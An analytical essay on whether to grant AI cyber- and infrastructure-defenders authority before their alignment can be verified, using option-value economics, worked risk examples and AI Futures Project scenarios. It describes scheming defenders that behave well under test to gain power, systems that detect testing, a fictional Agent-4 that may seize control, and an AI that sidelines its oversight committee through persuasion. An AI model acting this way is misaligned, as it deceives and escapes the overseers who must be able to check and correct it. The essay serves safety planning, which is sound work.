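# When to rely on AI defenders whose alignment cannot yet be verified, and what waiting is worth

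## What is being postponed, and against what danger

An AI defender is an AI system that holds information, access or authority to protect people or institutions against hostile or rogue AI. Software that watches a company's network for intruders is a modest example, and a system that ran a government's response to an AI-driven cyberattack would be a large one. The more a defender can see and do, the more useful it is, and the more damage it could cause if it pursued something other than what its owners want. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. Nobody can yet show which of the two an advanced system is. Developers and governments that want protection must therefore choose between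 relying on AI defenders now and waiting for better evidence about them while remaining exposed to hostile or rogue AI.

The danger is rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control and against human interests. The term excludes a criminal using a chatbot to write malware, since a person is still in charge. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect uncontrolled AI agents from public information, separates the two cases because the usual methods of threat analysis assume an adversary with human motives, speed and limits. The term also excludes accidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which a system works to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer switch it off, or many AI systems interact too fast for anyone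 to step in. Defenders guard against the adversarial kind, but relying on them too much could cause the accidental kind.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a powerful rogue system could threaten the United States as seriously as a hostile state can. Such a system would combine human or superhuman ability with the speed and reach of software, and it might be impossible to deter. This argument concerns future systems and has little experimental evidence behind it. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-replication, and judged the case "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of losing control. The evidence was weak mainly because the test settings were artificial.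 The studies also covered systems only up to mid-2025, so we can conclude little from the review about stronger ones.

The vulnerability window is the period in which rogue AI is a serious threat and no trusted AI defender is in place. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened. This makes it hard to tell when the window opens, so anyone who decides to wait is guessing whether it already has. Installing a defender whose alignment is unverified replaces some of the risk from other AIs with the risk that the defender itself is misaligned, so it does not fully close the window.

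### An agent that advises and an agent that acts

Dykstra's (2026) paper on the security of software agents, *Accountable partial understanding*, contrasts a cyber-defence agent that only recommends actions with one that can quarantine machines, revoke credentials or change firewall rules by itself. Suppose an intruder has taken over an employee's laptop at night and is spreading from machine to machine. The recommending agent asks the duty operator to approve cutting off four machines and cancelling an account, and the intruder has the minutes before the operator agrees to keep spreading. The acting agent cuts the machines off in seconds, and the operator works out afterwards what it did and why.

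The appeal of an acting agent is its speed, which may be indispensable against a rogue AI that also works at machine speed. But the agent can also block legitimate users, revoke the wrong credentials or take a step that hides the intruder's real path, and an attacker may provoke such mistakes by feeding it misleading signals. Dykstra is concerned with agents that err or that outsiders manipulate, but the contrast between recommending and acting is sharper when the agent is misaligned. A misaligned agent that only recommends would have to mislead a person who can still check its advice and refuse it, while one that acts could lock the operators out of their own network.

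Delegation means relying on AI defenders for work that humans no longer check well enough to stop a defection, in which a defender turns against the people it is supposed to protect. The software's formal permissions do not determine whether this has happened. An operator who approves every proposal because hundreds arrive each night, all marked urgent, has delegated in practice. Dykstra warns that this kind of human oversight becomes a ritual that attackers can exploit.

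### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, distinguished two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs*. A trust handoff puts AIs in a position where they could do catastrophic harm if they chose to. A decision handoff lets AIs make decisions on their own, formally or in practice. Either kind can be small or large.

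In the small trust handoff, a programmer lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write most of a program. Tests of the model's hacking ability suggest that it could hide security holes the programmer would never notice, but the programmer assumes it probably didn't. The large handoff comes from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group. In September 2027, thousands of copies of a fictional AI system, Agent-4, are running in its developer's data centres. Agent-4 has helped secure the network it runs on, advises the company's leaders, and is now designing its successor. It appears obedient. If it is not, the company is in serious trouble, and Agent-4 and its descendants may well end up controlling the world.

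In a small case of handing decisions to AI, a programmer stops choosing how to organise the program and accepts whatever the agent suggests unless it is obviously absurd. In the large case, set in July 2028, an AI system formally obeys a human oversight committee but has in effect negotiated a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart on its own. The committee does not object. Each time it did in the past, the system patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the members came round. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

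The two do not always go together. A board might hire a trustworthy chief executive, one who would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still regret handing over decisions because the newcomer wants a different kind of organisation. Conversely, AIs could in principle make every important decision under controls so tight that they could never seize power, although Kokotajlo finds this hard to picture.

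Postponing reliance on AI defenders mainly means postponing trust handoff. An unverified defender is dangerous because of the harm it could do if it is misaligned, whether or not a person signs off on its decisions. Dykstra's acting agent starts as a small trust handoff; giving an agent control of a national power grid, or of the data centres where AI companies train their models, would be a very large one. Decision handoff also matters because fast defence tends to require it.

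One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected to this vocabulary, pointing out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all agreed to, yet nobody says the shareholders have "handed off trust". The reader would rather ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and whether one AI holds power or several competing ones do. Kokotajlo treats both handoffs as matters of degree, so the disagreement is partly about wording. But the objection still applies to any plan in which the handoff happens on a single day, because a network operator can grant authority over one server at a time, and nobody may notice when the total becomes dangerous.

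### Postponing, pausing, refusing

Postponing reliance on AI defenders means withholding unchecked authority from them for now while keeping the option of granting it later. In the meantime, the agent that makes recommendations can keep working, and so can much stronger systems, provided that humans or other safeguards could stop them. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a spectrum from treating an AI as a worst-case schemer to trusting it with everything. Postponement means staying near the cautious end for the time being.

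Pausing AI development, where developers stop making their systems more capable or governments stop them, is different from waiting to rely on AI defenders. People easily confuse the two, since a plan may include both and end both at once. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a draft plan of this kind for a responsible AI company. The company has a lead of one to twelve months, which is how long it can slow down before a rival overtakes it. It keeps building stronger systems until they are just capable enough to take over AI safety research. It then pauses, uses most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy, and ends the pause by handing them the management of further AI progress.

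Under the same plan, the two acts can also happen separately. The company might keep building stronger systems without handing over to them, for example because its controls still work on them. Or it might hand over without ever pausing. The second is more likely in practice, according to the roadmap. Companies would keep scaling, humans would become too slow to follow what the systems are doing, and the handoff would happen without anyone deciding on it.

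Pausing AI development, unlike only postponing reliance on defenders, also changes the danger. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Under such an agreement, the rogue threat should also grow more slowly, so waiting to rely on defenders would do less harm. A single company or country that holds back its own defenders while rivals race ahead does not get this benefit.

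Refusing AI defenders for good removes the option of using them later, which postponement keeps. Kokotajlo suggests that an ideal world might never make a large handoff of either kind, or might make both together only once there is a high degree of assurance that this is wise. Today those two policies would look the same from outside. They would differ once good evidence arrived, because someone who had only postponed should then act on it. In decision theory, the extra value of keeping a choice open while such evidence is still to come is called option value.

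### Why good behaviour under test does not prove alignment

Verification means gathering evidence strong enough to tell an aligned defender from a misaligned one that behaves well under test. Suppose a developer runs Dykstra's acting agent through a thousand simulated intrusions and it isolates the right machines every time. An aligned agent would produce that record, but so would one that is scheming, which is researchers' term for an agent with quite different aims behaving well under observation to gain wider authority. The developer cannot tell from the exercises which one it has. It needs to know how the agent will behave once it holds real credentials for the whole network and nobody can stop it, and no exercise can reproduce those conditions without actually handing over the network.

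*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a behavioural test gives only a finite record of what a system did under particular conditions. Such tests can expose specific failures and show how a system holds up against known kinds of pressure, but they don't show how it behaves under other conditions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites formal results indicating that finite observations cannot in general certify alignment over an open-ended range of situations, though narrower systems and narrower properties may be checkable. This exception matters for defenders because a firewall agent with a short list of permitted actions is much closer to being checkable than an agent free to plan its own campaign against a rogue AI.

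All of this is more worrying if AI systems can tell a test from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that they now often can, which makes test results less trustworthy. Of the eight properties Uuk and colleagues examined, situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, was the only one where the evidence leaned against systems having it. But they also call it the property most sensitive to how the studies are scored, and they covered older systems, so their finding is a weak reason to discount the later warning. They also suggest that, for the most dangerous behaviours, an experiment realistic enough to predict what happens outside the laboratory might be one that no responsible researcher would run, a problem that better test design may not solve.

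Inspecting a model's internal workings could in principle avoid the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes tools that aim to provide this more rigorous assurance, but current ones rest on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice. A lack of proof that a defender is aligned is not evidence that it is misaligned. A clean record should raise confidence in a defender only to the extent that a misaligned one would probably have failed the same tests.

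### What the choice turns on

Whether the operators should give the acting agent its powers tonight or next year depends partly on the delegation risk, which is the probability that relying on the defenders itself ends in catastrophe. This risk is determined by the chance that the agent is misaligned, the harm it could do, and the chance that someone would stop it. Waiting could help if tests improve, either in their detection rate (the share of misaligned systems they catch) or in their false-alarm rate (the share of aligned systems they wrongly fail). If neither rate will improve and no other evidence is coming, waiting only lengthens the window.

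The decision also depends on how likely a rogue AI is to do catastrophic harm in each month without a trusted defender, and whether that likelihood is rising. Finally, it depends on how far the operators could undo the delegation. If they could revoke the agent's credentials at any moment, a mistaken early grant might do little harm, and they would learn from watching the agent work. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might one day return decisions to humans of their own accord, and a reader replied that by then the humans may have lost the skill to make them.

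The same progress in AI that makes rogue systems more dangerous also makes candidate defenders more useful. According to Redwood Research, it also makes the defenders harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. A year's delay could therefore bring better tests, but also defenders that are harder to test.

Different guesses about these quantities lead to three positions. Advocates of waiting want humans to keep every AI defender under control until verification can tell an aligned one from a good imitation, and want AI development slowed to allow time for this. Advocates of early delegation expect that, when time is short, relying on AIs just capable enough for the work is less risky than waiting until much stronger and less trustworthy ones arrive. Advocates of partial delegation want to hand over some tasks, keep control of the rest, and use experience with small grants of authority to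 decide on larger ones.

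## How waiting can be worth more than acting

Suppose the operators of the acting agent have concluded that it would probably protect them better than they can protect themselves. Waiting to switch it on still has an option value if a better test may be coming and the operators may be unable to recover from a defection. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out this value and favors switching the agent on now. Economists have worked out when the option value is large enough to justify waiting, even when acting now looks worthwhile.

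### Irreversible choices

The idea entered economics through disputes over wild land. Arrow and Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an efficient policy will generally restrict an activity to some extent when its environmental costs are uncertain. Henry developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

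*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later reduced the argument to a choice about one tract of land over two periods. The owner can develop the land now, develop it later, or leave it alone, but she can never undo development. She will learn what the land is worth in the second period only when that period begins.

Suppose an owner's land will be worth 10 in the second period if she has preserved it. If she has developed it, it will be worth 20 if the nearby town grows and 4 if it doesn't, with equal chances. Developed land is therefore worth 12 on average, 2 more than preserved land. But if she waits, she can develop if the town grows and preserve if it doesn't, which gives her 20 or 10, or 15 on average. Waiting raises the expected value of the second period by 3, so she should wait unless developing early earns her more than 3 in the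 first period.

Those 3 units are the option value. In general,

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where P and D are the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The first term belongs to an owner who learns and then chooses, and the second to one who must choose on averages alone. The difference can never be negative, because the average of the better outcome is at least as high as the better of the two averages. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the second term where they should have used the first.

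The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, says this value comes from uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher stresses that nobody gains by postponing if they learn nothing in the meantime. The owner doesn't need to be averse to risk to benefit from waiting, since the 3 units are a gain on average. Economists also use "option value" for an older, unrelated quantity that depends on risk aversion and can be negative, so Arrow and Fisher called theirs "quasi-option value".

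Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls the learning in their model "independent learning", meaning that the information arrives with time whatever the owner decides. A new alignment test under development at an outside laboratory would provide this kind of information. Evidence from watching a defender at work is different because it comes only to those who have already given the defender some work to do. This is a large part of the case for delegating in parts.

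### How far above break-even

Business investment often raises the same problem. Pindyck (1990) observes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investments are largely irreversible, and that firms can usually delay them to wait for news about prices and costs.

Suppose a factory costs 1,000 to build and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 today, and next year the price will move to 150 or 50, with equal chances, and stay there. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year. If it builds now, it earns 100 at once and an average of 100 a year afterwards. Those earnings are worth 1,100 today, so the firm gains 100. If it waits a year and the price rises, the factory is worth 1,650 and the firm gains 650. If the price falls, the factory is worth 550 and the firm doesn't build. Waiting yields an average of 325 in a year's time, or about 295 in today's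 money. Building now is profitable, but waiting a year to decide is worth almost three times as much.

Values in real markets move all the time, so firms need to know how high a project's value must climb before they should stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel solved this problem in 1986, and Dixit and Pindyck made the solution standard in their 1994 textbook, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Let V be the current value of the finished project and I its cost, which the firm cannot recover. The firm should invest once V reaches

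V* = bI/(b − 1).

The number b is the root greater than one of the equation

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

Here σ is the volatility of V, the typical size of its yearly percentage swings, and r is the interest rate. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income, as a share of the project's value, that the firm gives up while it waits.

The formula follows from two conditions. The right to invest is worth A × V^b for some constant A. At the trigger, this must equal what the firm gets by investing, so A × V*^b = V* − I. The two values must also change at the same rate there, because otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. This means b × A × V*^(b−1) = 1. Multiplying the second equation by V* and substituting the first gives V* = b(V* − I), which rearranges to the formula.

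With a volatility of 0.2 and both rates at 0.04, the equation for b becomes 0.02 × b(b − 1) = 0.04, so b is 2 and V* is 2I. The firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the volatility is 0.4, the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost, because the firm learns more by waiting. If the volatility stays at 0.2 but the payout rate rises to 0.08, a value of 1.4 times the cost is enough, because the firm gives up more income by waiting.

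Some evidence suggests firms behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* finds that Canadian copper mines' decisions about capacity fit the theory and contradict the simpler rule of investing whenever value exceeds cost. But this finding is about how mine owners act, and the money they lose by getting the timing wrong is far less serious than the loss of a civilisation.

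The factor of two doesn't carry over to AI defenders, because nobody can look up the value of relying on one the way a mine owner can look up the price of copper. The formula also assumes that the firm can wait forever and lose only income. But it is still true that the bar for committing now is higher when there is more to learn and lower when more is lost by waiting.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), who works at an investment firm, applies this reasoning to companies buying AI systems. Suppose a system installed now would capture 30% of future improvements, while a company that waits has a 70% chance of adopting later. If the company would learn nothing extra by running the system now, faster AI progress makes waiting more attractive relative to buying, because the waiting company gains more from that progress on average. A developer choosing a defender may be in a similar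 position if today's defender is hard to replace. But Tewari's company faces no attacker, so it loses only a period of earnings by waiting.

### A test that arrives one period later

The main downside of waiting to rely on AI defenders is the risk from rogue AI during the vulnerability window. The following example includes that risk, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any study.

Suppose a government must decide whether to give an AI defender authority over the security of its power grid. There is a 20% chance that the defender is misaligned, and a misaligned defender has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the delegation risk of acting now is 10%. For simplicity, suppose also that an aligned defender stops every rogue AI.

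If the government waits one period, it will have a test that catches 80% of misaligned defenders and wrongly fails 10% of aligned ones. It will use the defender if the defender passes and do without one otherwise. Having no defender leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe from rogue AI, compared with 10% from delegating today, so a government that expected no test would delegate at once.

Suppose 1,000 governments are in this position, 200 with a misaligned defender and 800 with an aligned one. The test catches 160 of the misaligned defenders and misses 40. It passes 720 of the aligned ones and wrongly fails 80. The 760 governments whose defenders passed use them, and half of the 40 misaligned ones cause a catastrophe, which makes 20. The other 240 governments go without a defender, and 15% of them suffer a catastrophe from rogue AI, which makes 36. The total is 56 catastrophes, so the risk after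 the test is 5.6%, compared with 10% for delegating now.

Most of the remaining risk falls on the governments that went without a defender. Twelve of their 36 catastrophes result from false alarms, where the test rejected an aligned defender that would have protected them.

The 5.6% leaves out the waiting period itself. Call the risk of a rogue catastrophe during that period w, the window risk. Waiting is better if

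w + (1 − w) × 0.056 < 0.10,

which holds when w is below 0.044/0.944, or about 4.7%. So the government should wait if it thinks the period carries a 2% risk and delegate if it thinks the period carries 8%. If no test were coming, waiting would only add the window risk to the same 10%. The whole benefit of delay is therefore the 4.4 percentage points that the test takes off the later risk, and this is the option value in Fisher's sense.

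The result depends on the government knowing its numbers, but in practice it would be guessing at all of them. The 20% matters a great deal, and nobody can verify it. The example still shows which guesses matter most.

### When the test changes nothing

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Case | Risk after the test | Break-even window risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detection 80%, false alarms 10% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
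| Detection 40%, false alarms 10% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Detection 80%, false alarms 30% | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| Perfect test | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Detection 80%, false alarms 10%, 60% of defections reversed in time | 4.0%, the same as delegating now | 0% |

A test with half the detection rate still helps, but it justifies only about a third as much window risk. If the detection rate falls below about 17%, the test isn't worth using, because its false alarms do more harm than its detections do good. Even a perfect test cannot justify a window risk above 7.2%, because governments that learn their defender is misaligned still have no protection.

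In the last row of the table, the operators notice and undo 60% of defections in time, perhaps because they can revoke the defender's credentials. A misaligned defender then causes a catastrophe only 20% of the time, and the risk of delegating now is 4%.

Now suppose the government waits and the defender fails the test. Two thirds of the defenders that fail are misaligned (160 out of 240), so using one carries a risk of two thirds of 20%, or about 13%, compared with 15% for going without. A sensible government would therefore use the defender whether it passed or failed, so the test cannot change the decision and the option value is zero. If the government rejected failed defenders anyway, its later risk would be 4.4%, slightly worse than if it had never run the test. With these numbers, the test stops affecting the decision once the operators can reverse about 55% of defections.

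Likewise, according to *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, uncertainty has no effect on when a firm makes an investment it can undo. The grid's operators can undo only some defections, so a good enough test can still matter. If the test raised no false alarms, every defender that failed would be misaligned, and using one would carry a 20% risk. The government would then reject any defender that failed, and the option value would be 0.8 percentage points.

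The value of waiting for a test also depends on the risk from rogue AI without a defender. In the original example, a defender that passes carries a 2.6% risk and one that fails carries 33%. The test can change the decision only if the risk without a defender lies between those two figures. Below 2.6%, the government shouldn't use even a defender that has passed, and above 33%, it should use even one that has failed. So the two sides can agree about how good a test is and still disagree about whether to wait for it.

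### Waiting one month at a time

The test in the example only reveals whether the defender is misaligned, but the defender can also become safer over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes this benefit of going slowly from learning. When either kind of improvement arrives steadily, waiting is worthwhile as long as delegation risk falls by more each month than that month's rogue risk.

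The rule is the same comparison as before, over a shorter period. Suppose the delegation risk is x now and would be y after another month, and the rogue risk during that month is h. Delegating now goes well with probability 1 − x, while waiting and then delegating goes well with probability (1 − h)(1 − y). Waiting is therefore better when x − y exceeds h(1 − y). If the risks are small, 1 − y is close to one, and the condition becomes the rule that waiting is better when x − y exceeds roughly h.

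Suppose the delegation risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current value each month, while rogue AI poses a constant risk of 0.5% a month. The first month of waiting lowers the delegation risk by one percentage point, to 9%, and adds about half a point of risk from rogue AI. Each later month lowers the delegation risk by less. After seven months it is about 4.8%, and another month would lower it by slightly less than half a point, so the developer should delegate then. The total risk, including the seven months of waiting, is about 8.1%, compared with 10% for delegating at the start. If the risk from rogue AI were 2% a month, the developer should delegate at once.

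The gain in this example is modest even though the delegation risk more than halves, because the rogue risk during the wait offsets much of the improvement. The developer also should not wait for a defender with no risk, because the rogue risk accumulates if it never goes away. At 0.5% a month, the chance of a catastrophe without a defender exceeds 50% in under twelve years.

The rule comes from work on when to launch superintelligence. Binder (2021) weighed a background risk that accumulates over time against a one-off risk from the launch, and found that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, extended the idea in several directions. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, values a month's pause in AI development using a related condition, which he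 credits to Binder and Bostrom. None of the three wrote about when to rely on AI defenders.

In Bostrom's basic model, what accumulates during the wait is ordinary death. People die at a rate of 1/40 a year before the launch, and he assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to cut this to 1/1,400. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p and declines at a continuous rate k as safety work advances. With m for the death rate before the launch and n for the rate after it, the best waiting time in years is

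t = (1/k) × ln[p(m + k)/(m − n)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

If the starting risk is 20%, the formula gives no wait when safety work cuts the risk by 2% a year, and a wait of about eight months when it cuts the risk by 10% a year. The best wait is about two and a half years at 50% a year, but falls to about 15 months at 90%. When progress is very slow, the risk falls too little to justify waiting, and when it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that there is little reason to keep waiting.

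Bostrom's conclusion that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting doesn't transfer to AI defenders, because it counts only the interests of people alive now and depends on superintelligence bringing much longer lives. He notes that also counting future generations can in theory justify very long delays. A defender for a power grid offers protection rather than longer life, so its operators should replace mortality with rogue risk in his model and weigh it against the delegation risk.

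The month rule can also go wrong when progress comes in jumps. Suppose the 80% test will be ready in a year and nothing will improve before then. Waiting one more month brings no gain in any of the first eleven months, so a developer who looked only a month ahead would delegate immediately. But at a rogue risk of 0.3% a month, the window risk over the year is about 3.5%, below the 4.7% limit, so waiting for the test is better. At 0.4% a month, delegating now is very slightly better. The developer has to compare whole plans, and the month rule is a shortcut for when risk declines smoothly.

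The answer also changes when a system can pass or fail its tests. In another of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker starts out unsure whether the risk of a launch is 1%, 99% or something in between. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and the system is tested each time the risk falls by another fifth. A system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to tell them apart. Repeated results, however, do separate terrible systems from fairly safe ones.

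This model produces a policy of launching soon if the tests go well and continuing to work if they don't, rather than a fixed launch date. Bostrom finds that testing always improves the expected result, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. So someone who asks for a two-year delay in relying on defenders should also say which test results would shorten or extend it.

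### Waiting can be irreversible too

In Arrow and Fisher's model only development is irreversible, so an owner who preserves her land can always build on it later. Economists who applied the idea to climate change found irreversibility on both sides. A government that forces power companies to build expensive clean plants cannot get the money back if global warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so a government that delays cannot take back its emissions if warming turns out to be severe, which is a reason to act early. Kolstad and Pindyck both analysed this conflict. Which reason is stronger depends on the sizes of the two losses, and theory alone cannot settle it.

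The choice about defenders has the same structure. A misaligned defender may do damage that nobody can repair, and so may a rogue AI that strikes before any defender is in place. The worked example counts such a strike in the window risk, but leaves out less visible losses. A rogue AI might spend the waiting period copying itself onto machines around the world. This would cause no immediate harm, but the catastrophe would come later, and a defender installed after the test would face a stronger enemy.

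Suppose that, in addition to the window risk, there is a 10% chance that a rogue AI gains such a foothold during the wait. Suppose also that the foothold would add a 20% risk of catastrophe later, whether or not the government then uses a defender. The risk after the test rises from 5.6% to about 7.5%, and the highest window risk that justifies waiting falls from 4.7% to about 2.7%. An advocate of early delegation can therefore accept what Arrow and Fisher proved and still reject the case for waiting, by arguing that waiting is the irreversible choice.

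Even if deploying an AI defender and waiting are both irreversible choices, it doesn't follow that they are equally dangerous. That claim needs evidence, because a defender with authority over the grid might cause a catastrophe sooner than a rogue AI that still has to break in.

### Better information can favour acting sooner

Arrow and Fisher's owner has an all-or-nothing choice, and for her the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting. But many decisions about defenders are matters of degree, such as how many machines an agent may quarantine without asking. Epstein showed in 1980 that for such decisions the prospect of better information can push today's choice in either direction, depending on the shape of the costs and benefits, and he gave a condition under which it favours caution. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, caution is right in more cases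 than economists had generally recognised, but it can be the wrong response when people strongly prefer their welfare to stay even over time.

Better information improves the future because it lets people make better choices. Someone who dislikes a sharp contrast between a poor present and a rich future may take an irreversible step to get some of that improvement now. For example, a government that expects excellent alignment tests in two years expects to be much safer after that. If it cannot tolerate two very dangerous years first, it might give AI defenders more authority today than it would if no tests were coming.

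It is unclear whether governments would weigh the risks this way. The complication does not arise in the grid example because it has only two choices and one goal, which is to avoid catastrophe. Anyone who argues for delay because they expect much better tests soon still needs to show that the decision is close enough to this simple case.

### Whether anyone will use the option

A plan to decide later is not always an option in the economic sense. Tewari cites Adner and Levinthal (2004), who require a credible right to act later, a bounded downside, and a real decision at the end. A stock option meets all three conditions. The contract guarantees the firm's right to buy the shares, the firm can lose no more than it paid for the option, and it later decides whether to buy based on the share price.

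Postponing reliance on AI defenders may meet none of these conditions. A rival could overtake the developer during the wait and install its own defender, taking the decision out of the developer's hands. Unlike the loss from buying a stock option, the loss from waiting has no cap, because a rogue AI could cause a catastrophe in the meantime. The developer may also have no real decision to make at the end, if commercial or military pressure means the defender will go into service whatever the test shows.

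Suppose that in the worked example, this pressure creates a 50% chance that the government would use a defender even after it failed the test. The risk after the test then rises from 5.6% to 7.8%, and waiting is worthwhile only if the window risk is below about 2.4%. If the government would always ignore a failure, the option value is zero however good the test is. Bostrom makes the same point about his own model, in which tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results.

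A government can also make the opposite mistake and not use a defender that has passed the test, because officials still don't feel ready. The country is then left with the 15% rogue risk. If officials hold back like this after more than about 47% of passes, waiting for the test is worse than delegating now, even if the testing window itself carries no risk.

Bostrom suggests that officials could postpone a launch each time its date arrives, much as a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water may put it off a minute at a time. The discomfort is immediate and the benefit is not. This could happen even if no official is inconsistent, because each new group may have its own reasons to leave the decision to the next. He expects competition to prevent such repeated delays in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over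 timing.

A developer could guard against both failures by writing down, before the test, which results will lead it to delegate. But it would have to guess what the test will be able to measure, and the people who wrote the commitment may no longer be in charge when the result arrives.

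## The case for waiting until alignment is shown

The argument for waiting starts from scheming. Developers usually learn from failures by watching them happen and fixing the cause. They can't do this with a failure that first becomes visible when it is too late to recover, as Kokotajlo explained in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

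Kokotajlo therefore wants other grounds for trusting an AI, and he thinks three months is far too little time to find them. AI designs will probably change several times before superintelligence, and after some of those changes developers may have to stop, reassess and train again from scratch. Safer designs may also be less efficient. Today's systems do much of their reasoning in readable English. In his illustration, a system that passed its thoughts along in an internal code might be five times as efficient but far harder to monitor. A company with years to spare could accept the lower efficiency and keep the readable version, but a company in a race probably couldn't.

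### How Plan A buys time

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a year. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop AI systems from automating AI research at full speed.

The two governments first find the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Only a few factories make these chips, and most of them are in data centres too large to hide. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the group expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly from manufacturers' customer records. The governments then move the chips to licensed data centres where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. The monitoring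 devices don't exist yet, and Alexander thinks they would take one or two years to develop. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the world stops training new models while the negotiators settle the details.

When training resumes, companies must publish how they train their models. Customers' conversations and the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay private. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would be enough. He disagreed, because a company could behave well until the auditors left or persuade them that a dangerous experiment was harmless. Rival companies and academics reading the published record would be harder to fool.

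Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they reach AIs that match the best human experts at almost everything, a level the world could have reached in 2030, and they stop there. Companies can still run more copies of these AIs, so the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

The last part of the plan prepares for the agreement collapsing. Each country makes sure the other can destroy its new data centres, either by installing remote kill switches or by putting the data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A collapse should then return both countries to roughly the number of chips they had at the start.

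### Turning years into evidence

The extra years give researchers time for a sequence of work that begins with AI defenders. Several AIs from other companies watch everything an AI does and report anything suspicious to people. Other AIs try to get past the monitors, and researchers strengthen the system each time one succeeds. Kokotajlo thinks this can work up to human level, because a human expert can still say what the right behaviour would have been. Advocates of waiting are therefore happy to use AI defenders from the first day, if people could still stop a defection.

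Kokotajlo expects these controlled AIs to turn out misaligned in ordinary ways, such as sometimes being dishonest. Researchers would change the training, look inside the models, remove exercises that reward cheating and try again. He hopes that a couple of years of this work and a very large investment would produce AIs that understand honesty much as people do and act on it. Researchers could also explain when in training an AI learned the concept and when the concept began to guide its choices. He calls such an AI "non-robustly" aligned. It behaves well for reasons people understand, but nobody can guarantee what it will do in untested situations or that the AIs it builds will be honest too.

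The companies would then put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking a hundred times as fast as people. They might solve in a few years what human researchers alone probably couldn't solve in a decade. The hope is to build a new kind of AI whose good behaviour people can prove, and which can be trusted to design its successor.

Although it counts as waiting, this stage relies heavily on AIs. No human staff could check the work of a billion AI researchers, so people would have to place a great deal of trust in them in the mid-2030s, years before the official handoff, on evidence that Kokotajlo admits is not robust. The guarded data centres limit what a misaligned AI could do directly, and people may be able to check a proof that they could not have found themselves. But a misaligned workforce could still steer the research. According to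 Kokotajlo, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, expect the plan to fail even earlier, when officials approve AIs that only seem aligned. He thinks that with enough time people would probably avoid that mistake.

### What would end the wait

Alexander's condition for handing over control is being "very certain" that the AIs are fully aligned, which the group guesses could happen around 2040. The AIs would then take charge of what he calls the sovereignty layer of government. A president would still make policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Building superintelligence would require even stronger evidence, and Alexander would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure.

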